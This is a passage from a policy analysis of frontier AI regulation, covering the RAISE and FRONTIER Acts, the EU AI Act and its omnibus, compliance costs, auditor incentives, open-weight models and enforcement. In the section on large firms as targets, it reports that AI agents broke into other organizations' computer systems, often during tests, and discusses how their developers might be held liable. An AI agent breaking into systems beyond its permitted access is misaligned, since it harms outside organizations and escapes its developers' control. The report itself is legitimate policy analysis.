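New York's legislators tried to close this route. The RAISE Act as Hochul signed it in 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing to train, while California's law did not, according to JD Supra. The amended New York law defines a frontier model only by the number of computing operations used to train it, and the FRONTIER Act's definitions don't mention distillation either. New York's move to California's definition simplified compliance for companies that operate in both states, but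 it removed the specific coverage of distilled models.

A company could also divide itself, like the chatbot maker that split its users between two firms to stay under the audit threshold. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both count affiliates' revenue toward a developer's total, and the FRONTIER Act also counts their spending. But the FRONTIER Act bill defines an affiliate only in terms of control "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading a subsidiary that its parent owns directly might not count. This is probably a drafting mistake that legislators could easily fix.

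An early New York State Senate version of the RAISE bill would have let courts ignore a corporate structure and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably arranged it to limit their liability. It would also have made a company that bought all the rights to a frontier model responsible for it, so a developer could not leave the duties with a shell company.

Under the state laws, a company close to the $500 million threshold might also delay some December sales until January to gain another year of lighter duties. The FRONTIER Act applies its test every month to the past 36 months, so moving a sale by a few weeks gains very little. Its spending test also counts a cost the same way whether a company records it as an immediate expense or as an investment to write off over several years.

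The spending test also has a flaw, because it counts spending on security and evaluation. A developer at $990 million would reach the middle tier by spending another $10 million on safety tests, which gives it a reason to skip them. Excluding those costs would remove this disincentive, but companies might then label ordinary research as safety work.

### Duties that arrive by contract

Customers can require an exempt firm to do what the law doesn't. Suppose an exempt AI developer has $20 million in yearly revenue, and a bank offers it a $5 million contract on the condition that it hire an outside auditor for $400,000. At a 10 percent margin, the contract earns $500,000 before the audit, so the developer agrees to pay for it. The audit costs 2 percent of the developer's existing revenue, the same as if the law had required it.

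The FRONTIER Act could encourage such requests, because large developers would have to publish a summary of their audits, and the Commerce Department would publish a list of those that had registered. A purchasing department might treat the list as a sign of quality and ask a smaller developer why it isn't on it.

Large developers may pass duties on to their customers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use other companies' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under New York's law. But a developer with 72 hours to report an incident may first hear of it from a startup that uses its model, so it would have good reason to write a shorter deadline into the startup's contract. The early New York bill would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's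 liability to its customers, which suggests that its drafters expected developers to try this.

California's law is less than a year old and New York's has not taken effect, so the best evidence on whether exemptions protect exempt firms in practice comes from other fields, and it is mixed. Exempt banks kept their debit card fees, but websites that could be liable under the GDPR dropped small suppliers. The American AI rules put duties on developers, not on the companies that buy from them, so customers have less reason than those websites had to demand proof of compliance. A bank or hospital that answers to its own regulator may demand it anyway.

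## The EU AI Act's first years

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and a company's size matters much less than it does in the American laws. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. According to the European Commission's FAQ, it bans a few practices such as certain kinds of social scoring, requires companies to disclose chatbots and deepfakes, places its heaviest product duties on high-risk systems, and adds no rules for other systems. After ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks.

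An AI system can be high-risk under the Act for two reasons. It may be a safety component of a product that already needs outside certification, such as a medical device or a lift. Or it may have a use listed in an annex to the Act, in areas such as education, credit and recruitment.

### The duties, step by step

Take a startup that sells software for ranking job applicants. The startup is the "provider", the company that builds the system and puts it on the market, and the employers that use it have lighter duties. The provider's duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* lists and the law firm Taylor Wessing summarizes, come in roughly this order:

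1. Work out what could go wrong, such as the software ranking women lower, and keep reducing those risks for as long as the product is on sale.
2. Check that the training and test data are relevant and representative.
3. Design the software so that it logs its own operation, a person can oversee it, and it is accurate and secure enough for its purpose.
4. Write technical documentation that lets an official judge whether the product complies, and instructions for the employers that use it.
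5. Set up a quality management system, which means written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping, with named people responsible for them.
6. Carry out a conformity assessment, a check of the product against these requirements before sale.
7. Sign a declaration of conformity, put the CE mark on the product and register it in an EU database.
8. Monitor the product after sale, correct faults, report serious incidents, and repeat the assessment if the product changes substantially.

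The recruitment startup does step 6 itself. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as facial recognition may need an outside certifier. AI in a medical device goes through the certifier that checks the device. A shortage of certifiers, like the one that held up European medical devices, would therefore delay AI in regulated products but very few of the listed uses.

Providers of general-purpose models have a shorter list of duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Publishers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth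 of the American threshold. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

The dates have changed since 2024, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs to August 2028.

| Date | What starts to apply |
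|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain practices; a duty to train staff in AI, which legislators weakened in 2026 |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models (models already on the market have until August 2027) |
| August 2, 2026 | Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content from systems that were on the market before August 2026; a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material |
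| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses (originally August 2, 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally August 2, 2027) |

In early December 2026, the rules in the first four rows were in effect. No provider has yet had to carry out the eight steps above, so nobody can compare the market before and after them. The evidence is forecasts, surveys and companies' accounts of how they prepared, and most of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

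### Why the cost estimates differ so much

The most quoted figure for the cost of complying with the Act comes from a 2021 study that the think tank CEPS led for the Commission. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* reports that the study put the first-year cost for a company with 50 employees and one product at €216,000 to €319,000. That includes the one-time cost of setting up a quality management system from nothing. The study put the technical requirements for a single system at about €29,000 a year, or 17 percent of an assumed development cost of €170,000. Most of the remaining €190,000 to €290,000 does not depend on how many products the company sells.

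Nearly all of a small provider's compliance bill is fixed cost, the F defined earlier. A €300,000 bill would take 10 percent of the revenue of a startup with €3 million in sales. A company with ten high-risk products could spread the cost of its quality management system over all of them.

Critics then used the study to produce much larger cost estimates. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization receives money from technology companies, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. He put the cost for a small business with €10 million in turnover at up to €400,000. Moritz Laurer and two other contributors to the CEPS study replied that the 17 percent applies only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that are not already doing any of the required work.

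The estimates range from €29,000 to €400,000 mostly because they count different things. The low one covers an additional product, and the high ones cover a company starting from zero. All of them date from before anyone had written the technical standards that will define adequate testing, so even the engineering cost was a guess.

Lobbying often obscures the difference between the cost of complying for a company's first high-risk product and for later ones. ACT, a trade association for small software companies that has received much of its money from Apple, says compliance for a single high-risk product costs hundreds of thousands of euros. That estimate is plausible for a small company's first product but probably far too high for its second.

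Later researchers have mostly asked companies whether compliance is a burden, not what they spent on it. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) conducted 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants in September and October 2025. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, which represents AI companies, gave the researchers access to its networks. They spoke to companies such as SAP, BMW and the translation company DeepL, and to civil society groups. They chose participants for variety, so the study can show what happens in some companies but not how often.

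The interviews help explain why costs vary so widely. The online bank N26 said that about 90 percent of the Act's conformity assessment overlaps with what German banking rules already require. It objected to documenting the same things twice, but a startup without documentation procedures would have to create them. At Tiplu, a medical software company, the head of compliance had worked for about a year and a half with a developer who was also interested in regulation. Empion, which makes recruitment software, said it had always treated documentation as part of good engineering.

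If N26 is typical, companies from heavily regulated industries have an advantage that doesn't depend on size, so a small bank may be better prepared than a large software company.

### How many startups are high-risk

The total cost also depends on how many companies the high-risk duties cover. In 2021 the Commission estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute collected public descriptions of 628 German AI startups and their 2,451 products or uses, then classified them with a language model and had legal experts review the results. Of the 559 startups it could classify, it put 25.4 percent in the high-risk class, 26.3 percent in the class with disclosure duties and 48.3 percent in the low-risk class.

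The institute concluded that the high-risk share is well above the Commission's assumption. But the Commission counted applications, while the institute classified each startup by its riskiest application, so a startup with four products counts as high-risk if just one of them is.

The average startup in the data had 3.9 uses. If each use had the same independent chance p of being high-risk, the share of startups with at least one would be

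1 − (1 − p)^3.9

Setting this equal to 25.4 percent gives a p of about 7 percent, which is within the Commission's range. The real share of uses is probably higher because one startup's products tend to resemble each other, and it would be 25 percent if each startup's products all fell in the same class. The study therefore doesn't show that the Commission was wrong about applications, but it does show that about a quarter of German AI startups may have to set up a quality management system. The share of startups matters more for competition because each company pays that cost once.

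The count has other weaknesses. The share could be anywhere from 23 to 34 percent, depending on how the 69 unclassified startups are classified. The institute also finished its work before the Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk class in May 2026, and it has a stake in the result. Bavaria's digital ministry paid for the study as part of a program that helps companies comply with the Act, and the study recommends giving startups more support and delaying the high-risk duties.

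### Who wrote the details

The Act states goals, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A product that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply. Two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards through a joint committee. National standards institutes send experts, whose employers usually pay for their time. A company that can spare an engineer for years of meetings therefore has more influence than a startup that can't.

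Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. That is a large share for a committee interpreting people's rights, but it doesn't show that large companies gained over small ones. The Act also requires governments to help small companies take part in standard-setting, though a startup may still have no engineer to spare for it.

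The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and at first expected them in 2025. A legal technology company told Hacker and colleagues that they would probably arrive in August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to begin. The delay hurts small companies most, because a standard is the cheapest way to learn what the law requires and the alternative is to hire a lawyer.

Civil society groups blamed the industry for the delays. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organization, found it somewhat hypocritical for companies to cause delays and then cite them as a reason to reopen the law. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights group, said the largest technology companies were delaying on purpose. The study presents these statements as opinions and offers no proof of intent. Standards committees work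 by consensus and are often slow even when nobody is trying to delay them.

The code of practice for general-purpose models arrived much sooner. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, many of them academics, to lead the drafting, and more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups contributed. The experts published three drafts for comment, then the final text on July 10, 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act.

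Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that signs may rely on it to show compliance. A provider that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Meta can afford the lawyers for that, while a small developer may have little choice but to accept terms that its larger rivals helped to discuss.

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a similar German group, complained that the model providers had received privileged access. The providers had their own workshops with the experts, while other participants mostly joined large online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote for other people's. Campaigners also objected to the third draft, which moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every leading developer had to assess to an optional list. This resembles the narrow definition of safety in OpenAI's 2026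 blueprint, which Khan called convenient for developers.

However, the Act itself lets the Commission invite providers to help draft the code, and they know their models best. Meta was among the companies with better access and still rejected the result. The most expensive chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk, so any concession in it mainly lowered the leading developers' costs and didn't raise those of smaller rivals. The evidence for unequal access is fairly good, but the evidence that it hurt small competitors is weak. The public may have lost more than they did, if the experts narrowed the list of risks because the companies asked them to.

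### A rewrite six days before the deadline

The AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI omnibus, took effect on July 27 and postponed them by 16 months, along with a 12-month delay for the duties on AI in regulated products. Legislators said the delays were needed because standards were late and national authorities were slow to start, so they were correcting an unfinished system rather than responding to an accident.

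In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for these, but the duties will now begin even if the standards are late again.

One part of the omnibus does look like a reaction to a scandal. Apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes had spread quickly, and legislators added a ban on such systems, which began to apply after about four months. Most of the Act's duties are procedural, but the ban forbids an outcome. A provider whose general image generator could foreseeably make such pictures must have reasonable and adequate safeguards, which a large company may find easier to demonstrate. Companies of any size must stop selling apps made for this purpose.

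The omnibus also extended relief to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized class but are not yet large. According to the law firm Steptoe, these companies have fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet below a set limit. The Commission estimated that the change would help 8,250 more companies. Small mid-caps can use a simplified form for technical documentation, which certifiers must accept, and scale their quality management systems to their size. They also face lower maximum fines. For most violations, the maximum for a large company is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while for a small mid-cap it is whichever is lower. For a company with €100 million in turnover, the maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million.

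ACT had lobbied for this change, arguing that its members would hopefully outgrow the smaller class. The extension reduces the disadvantage of growing past 250 employees, the limit of that class, but companies still lose the relief when they become large. As with the American bank thresholds in 2018, middle-sized companies gained relative to both smaller and larger ones. Smaller companies also benefited, because the simplified quality management system, previously only for companies with fewer than ten employees, is now open to all small and medium-sized ones. It excludes those with partner or linked companies, so a startup could lose access by selling a quarter of its shares to a large corporation.

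The omnibus also extends the right to test AI with real users before sale. Providers of listed systems already had this right, under a plan with safeguards. Providers of AI in certified products such as medical devices gain it too, and each country may allow similar tests for products such as cars and aircraft. ACT presents the change as a gain for recruitment and credit software, but providers of that software already had the right. The change probably helps newcomers most, since an established manufacturer can learn from devices it has already sold.

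Another change favors companies that are already large. The Commission's AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of most systems whose model and product are made by the same company or corporate group. Google can deal with one regulator for an assistant built on its own model, while a startup that builds a similar assistant on Google's model deals with national authorities. The startup might still prefer national authorities, because the AI Office can inspect offices and impose fines. By late 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents.

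A company that turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one depends on the original provider for information. The 2024 Act already required that provider to supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly prohibited customers from using its system this way. The omnibus specifies what the provider must supply, including known limitations and failure modes, and adds fines for refusing. But it keeps the exception, so a large supplier can still decide in its terms whether startups may build high-risk products on its system.

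Help for small companies has been slower to arrive. The omnibus gives governments until August 2, 2027, to open regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under an authority's supervision. That is only four months before the duties for listed uses begin.

### Who gained from the delay

Every provider of a high-risk system gained time, but those that had done nothing gained the most. Suppose two companies sell similar recruitment software. One spends €300,000 to be ready by August 2026. The other waits and would need another 16 weeks after the deadline, during which it could not sell. If its sales are €50,000 a week and its customers switch to the prepared company, that company gains

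16 weeks × €50,000 = €800,000

At a profit of 25 cents per euro, this is €200,000, which would have repaid two thirds of what the prepared company spent. The postponement reduced the gain to zero. The slower company can now wait until 2027 to spend its money, and it may spend less because it may have standards and official templates to follow by then. The prepared company may have to redo some of its work when the standards appear.

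Something like this had begun before the Commission proposed a delay. In the autumn of 2025 Maria Zerhusen, head of research at Empion, told Hacker and colleagues that companies without a regulator to fear were ignoring the Act and that "the ones who play by the rules are the ones who lose out". Empion makes recruitment software and had prepared early, so it may well have lost part of its lead in 2026. But this is one executive's complaint, and the study has no sales figures. It also reports that some other companies had deliberately put off full compliance until supervisors were in place.

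The delay probably did not uniformly favor large companies. Hacker and colleagues found that larger companies in particular had begun to set up formal compliance systems, so they may have lost more of a head start than small ones that had waited. But they can absorb the loss more easily than a small company that prepared early. Kolain had suggested a different kind of relief, in which the rules would not be strictly enforced against small and medium-sized companies for the first two years. That would have given small companies an advantage over large ones, whereas the omnibus gave both the same extra months.

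Early preparation may still pay off with customers. Several companies said clients were already asking about the Act, and Tiplu had seen tenders requiring a product to meet all present and future legal requirements. Hacker and colleagues report that clients are moving toward large suppliers because they assume these are more compliant, much as websites did after the GDPR. They cite the forklift maker Jungheinrich, which praised Adobe and Microsoft and saw major deficits among smaller suppliers. Jungheinrich may have been right about those suppliers, so this is weak evidence of a bias toward large firms.

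Companies whose products are already on the market when the duties begin may gain the most. The Act exempts those products unless their design later changes significantly, and the omnibus clarifies that selling a single unit before the date exempts later units of the same model. If one company first sells its recruitment software in November 2027 and another sells an identical product from January 2028, only the second has to comply. The exemption ends in August 2030 for products for public authorities and has no end date for other products.

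Legislators moved the start of the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, which gave companies 16 more months to bring products under this exemption. The exemption protects existing sellers of any size and puts the full cost of compliance on newcomers, as the extensions for European medical devices did. A company could also rush out a basic version in late 2027, then describe each later improvement as minor to avoid the duties. The exemption may be worth less for AI than for medical devices such as scalpels, because a company that never significantly changes its software will soon have an outdated product.

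Startup funding is the closest thing to observed market data. The appliedAI Institute for Europe found no difference in private funding between startups it classified as high-risk and others, although a quarter of the startups it classified faced the heaviest duties. Investors may have overlooked the cost of these duties, considered it small, or expected politicians to postpone them.

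## When auditors, rivals or the public gain instead

Much of what companies spend on complying with a rule becomes someone else's income. In the first week after the GDPR took effect, privacy-compliance suppliers were the only kind of supplier to gain customers. Auditors have benefited this way the longest, because American law has required listed companies to buy their services since the 1930s and required them to buy more after Enron.

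### Accounting firms after Enron

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act both hurt and helped accounting firms. It barred them from selling several kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, but section 404 required those companies to buy a bigger audit, at a median extra cost of $219,000 in GAO's 2025 study. Not all of this was profit, since the bigger audit took more work. The consulting ban also created business for competitors, because a company that needed help designing its controls had to hire a firm other than its auditor.

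The largest accounting firms already dominated the market. Mergers had reduced the "Big Eight" to five by 1998, and Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four. GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) found that these four audited 98 percent of listed companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. A market shared equally by four firms has a score of 2,500 on the HHI, a standard measure of concentration, which is above the level that American authorities call highly concentrated. Section 404 gave the four firms more work to sell, though it didn't cause this concentration.

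The four largest firms, however, audited only 22 percent of listed companies with less than $100 million in revenue in 2006, down from 44 percent in 2002. Section 404 probably contributed by keeping their staff busy with large clients, and medium-sized accounting firms took over many of the small ones.

Many small accounting firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also introduced government-supervised inspections of auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, counted more than 600 of them. The firms that left had worse inspection records than those that stayed, and their former clients' new auditors were more willing to warn investors that a company might fail. Fixed costs probably drove out some competent firms too, but the act seems to have removed mostly weaker ones.

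*I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a technology auditor's column for Federal News Network, similarly argues that a credible AI audit market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them with poor work. The columnist has an obvious interest in such rules, but the accounting evidence suggests the argument can be right.

### Licensed auditors for frontier AI

The FRONTIER Act would create two markets for auditors. Large frontier developers would need to hire an outside auditor every year, who would check only whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. This auditor would need relevant expertise but no license. Very large developers would also need an independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their frameworks and other safety measures are good enough.

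The bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives describes the licensed auditor's work in some detail:

1. The auditor gets access to the developer's unredacted records, systems and staff.
2. At least every six months, it sends a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, listing any weaknesses and recommending corrections.
3. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the auditor has another 7 days to say whether that is enough.
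4. If the auditor concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model.

A provisional suspension would last up to 45 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. At Anthropic's August 2026 revenue rate of $65 billion a year, 45 days is worth about $8 billion. A suspension would probably cover one model and cost much less, but even a small part of $8 billion would far exceed what an auditor is likely to earn from the contract. A developer would therefore have a strong reason to want a friendly auditor, and under the July bill it would choose its own.

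Congress tried to limit this conflict of interest. A developer could not tie its yearly auditor's pay to the results, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. Licensed auditors would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. These rules would not stop a developer from replacing a critical auditor when the contract ends.

The pressure on the auditor can be written as a comparison. Suppose an auditor has n clients and earns the same profit from each. A critical report raises the chance that it loses the client by q. If it hides the problem instead, there is a chance r that the truth comes out and the government takes away its license, which costs it all n clients. Honesty pays when

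r × n > q

If q is 20 percent and r is 5 percent, an auditor with one client does better by hiding the problem, because 5 percent is less than 20. An auditor with five clients does better by reporting it, because 5 × 5 percent is 25 percent, which is more than 20. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that large audit firms have more to lose from a bad audit because they have more clients.

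There are only about five frontier laboratories, so the auditor with the most reason to be honest might be a monopolist that audited all of them, and it would have a great deal of pricing power. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor starting a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first one able to take on work, even if no other auditor had a license by then. Those without one could be fined up to $1 million a day. Unlike the shortage that held up European medical devices, a shortage of these auditors would not delay startups, because they would not need one.

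DeAngelo's argument also has a counterexample in Arthur Andersen, which audited more than 2,000 listed companies but still approved Enron's accounts. Enron paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. The firm as a whole had far more to lose than that, but the partners who handled Enron depended heavily on that one client. An AI auditor with five clients could have the same problem if a separate team worked for each.

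The bill would also require the government to revoke the license of an auditor whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction. This gives auditors a reason to report every weakness they find, and perhaps some trivial ones to be safe. But the bill also protects licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A small auditor might never be able to insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster without some protection, but the bill's protection leaves auditors with little to lose except their licenses.

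The office that would license and supervise these auditors may be weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the earlier discussion draft authorized $100 million a year for its agency and special pay for technical experts, while the July bill does little more than define the official in charge. If that official has few experts, the government will depend on the auditors' judgment. But under the bill, GAO would report every year on the number of licensed auditors, barriers to entering the market and the auditors' independence from the industry.

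Organizations that promote AI auditing welcomed the bill. Fathom praised it as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the policy director of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Others doubt that the market will produce real independence. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records that companies make at the time. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation of its models will create meaningful oversight.

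The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed in September that developers no longer choose their auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. On November 19 Representative Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would let the government assign evaluators. In the comparison above, assignment makes q very small, because a developer cannot replace an auditor it did not choose. Even an auditor with a single client would then have a reason to be honest, which should help new auditors compete with established ones. Officials would hold the power to choose, so auditors might try to please them instead.

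The change may never become law in this form. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Auditors could also profit without making anyone safer, because developers would pay for assessments whether or not the tests were reliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessments could reduce conflicts of interest, but that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still notoriously difficult to build.

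### Open-weight models and the reach of the rules

Developers may also gain if a rule burdens their competitors but doesn't apply to them. Publishers of open-weight models are the most obvious candidates, and many of the best such models come from Chinese companies that American officials can't easily inspect or fine.

OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers in 2026 about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that a developer who releases a model's weights can no longer revoke anyone's access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. OpenAI, which has published an open model of its own, has concentrated on distillation. American officials accuse Chinese developers of using it to copy American models cheaply. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his agency sees this as a form of intellectual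 property theft.

David Sacks and other critics reply that rules against open models would remove the leading laboratories' competitors. Some fear that if the government treats distillation as theft, it will in effect restrict even open models developed without it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, worries about the effect on researchers, who can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones.

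The safety argument and the commercial interest are hard to separate because both depend on whether a developer can withdraw its model. In June 2026 Anthropic was able to take Fable 5 off the market within hours of a government order. Nobody could have done that with a model that thousands of people had downloaded, which supports Amodei. But a business that had built its product on Fable lost it overnight. One that ran an open model on its own computers had no such risk, so customers have reason to choose open models for the same feature that worries safety officials.

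Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Whether that would be neutral depends on the standard. Chinese and American developers could both pass a test of whether a model helps people build weapons. A requirement that developers be able to withdraw a model after release would exclude every open-weight model, including American ones. When Axios published its article, the government had not yet written detailed safety standards for American models, so it was unclear which kind of rule Bessent meant.

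Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions on a Massachusetts bill don't fit the simplest version of the capture charge, that strict rules mainly help the leading laboratories. Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent tests every six months, public reports on the findings, and penalties that the state attorney general could enforce in court. OpenAI endorsed a later version without those provisions. Perhaps OpenAI thought the tests would cost it more than they would cost its competitors, or perhaps Anthropic cares more about safety or about its reputation for it. The companies' agreement about open models is better evidence for the critics, because limits on those models would mostly affect other companies.

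On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were already adopting Chinese open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to their report, companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. The chairs consider this a security risk that would take years to undo, and recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while building up American open models.

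The report does not list escaping regulation among the reasons for the shift, and American rules probably cost too little to explain it. If a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue spent $50 million on audits and safety reports, it could recover the money by raising prices 0.25%. A customer choosing a model that costs a fraction as much would hardly notice that increase. Rules are more likely to affect the choice by delaying new American models or by making existing ones less dependable, as the sudden withdrawal of Fable did. The Chinese developers therefore seem to have gained mainly from price and quality, not from American rules.

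The chairs' proposal would send some business to OpenAI and Anthropic, because contractors that had to stop using Chinese models would need replacements. Publishers of American open models might gain more, because their products are the closest substitutes and the chairs want to support them.

The FRONTIER Act would apply unevenly to foreign models. Its definitions cover any developer operating in interstate or foreign commerce, so a Chinese company could have duties on paper. An emergency order naming a model would also cover models that others had made by modifying its weights. The Commerce Department could tell American companies to stop using such a model, but it would struggle to recall copies downloaded abroad.

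### Large firms as targets

Regulators and plaintiffs usually pursue well-known companies, and in the autumn of 2026 they pursued the leading AI developers. Earlier that year, AI agents from several companies had broken into other organizations' computer systems, often during tests.

Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, a report for the news site CyberScoop, found broad agreement that the companies should be held responsible for the hacks, but much less agreement about how. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. No one at these companies told an agent to break in. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specializes in AI governance, argued that only the company responsible for the first such incident could claim not to have known that agents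 might do this, because companies that had incidents later would have had a warning.

Other experts suggested treating the break-ins as unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate without a new law. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, according to Axios.

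Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the same two companies as soon as that month. The AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent would be almost $2 billion at its August revenue rate. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think an exemption for research puts the tests outside the Act.

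The broadest challenge was a lawsuit that Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed in San Francisco on November 12. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, and asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. As of early December, the FTC was still investigating and the Commission had not announced formal proceedings.

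On paper, the law is harsher to small companies than this pattern suggests. A €15 million fine is 3 percent of turnover for a company with €500 million in sales, but 30 percent for one with €50 million. But regulators decide whom to investigate, and a small developer's accident attracts less attention. France's privacy regulator fined Google €100 million over cookies and Le Figaro's website €50,000. The leading developers had also published many of their own incidents, which gave investigators a place to start. A competitor that looked less carefully for incidents, or kept quiet about them, would have been harder to pursue.

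Enforcement can also impose a procedural reform on a single company. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, for violating an earlier privacy order. The FTC also required a new privacy committee on the board and regular reviews by an independent assessor. Such requirements carry fixed costs that usually burden small firms most, but only Facebook had to pay them. An agreement between the FTC and Anthropic or OpenAI could similarly impose requirements on that company alone.

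A large company can take these losses without losing ground to its rivals. Facebook's share price rose when news of the expected fine came out. If the FTC and the Commission fined OpenAI and Anthropic the same share of revenue, neither would gain on the other, and Google might gain on both. A court order to stop development would change the market far more. It would ordinarily bind only the five defendants and those acting with them, so a competitor outside the lawsuit, including one in China, could keep developing AI. The plaintiffs want to reduce a danger to everybody, but winning might also shift the defendants' business to such competitors.

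### Counting what the public gains

Studies of market share leave out the people safety rules are mainly meant to protect. An AI agent may expose the records of a hospital that never bought anything from the agent's developer, and that harm does not appear in the developer's sales or market share.

Suppose an audit duty drives the smallest of four AI developers out of the market and raises the HHI from 3,000 to 3,580, as in the earlier example. Customers spend $10 billion a year, so if weaker competition raises prices by 2 percent, they pay $200 million more. If the audits prevent five accidents a year that would each have cost outsiders $10 million, the public gains $50 million but is worse off overall. If each accident would have cost $100 million, the public gains $500 million and is better off, even though the HHI rises by the same 580 points.

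Market concentration can be part of how a rule benefits the public. DeFond and Lennox found that audit quality improved after more than 600 small accounting firms stopped auditing listed companies, though a count of firms would have shown a loss of competition. A safety rule that drove out the most careless AI developers would look equally bad in a study of market shares.

Accidents are hard to count because rules that require companies to report them also increase the number on record. Suppose 40 serious incidents happen in the year before a law and companies disclose a quarter of them. If 30 happen the next year and companies report nine tenths, the number on record rises from 10 to 27 even though fewer incidents happened.

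| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 40 | 30 |
| Share that companies reported | 25% | 90% |
| Incidents on record | 10 | 27 |

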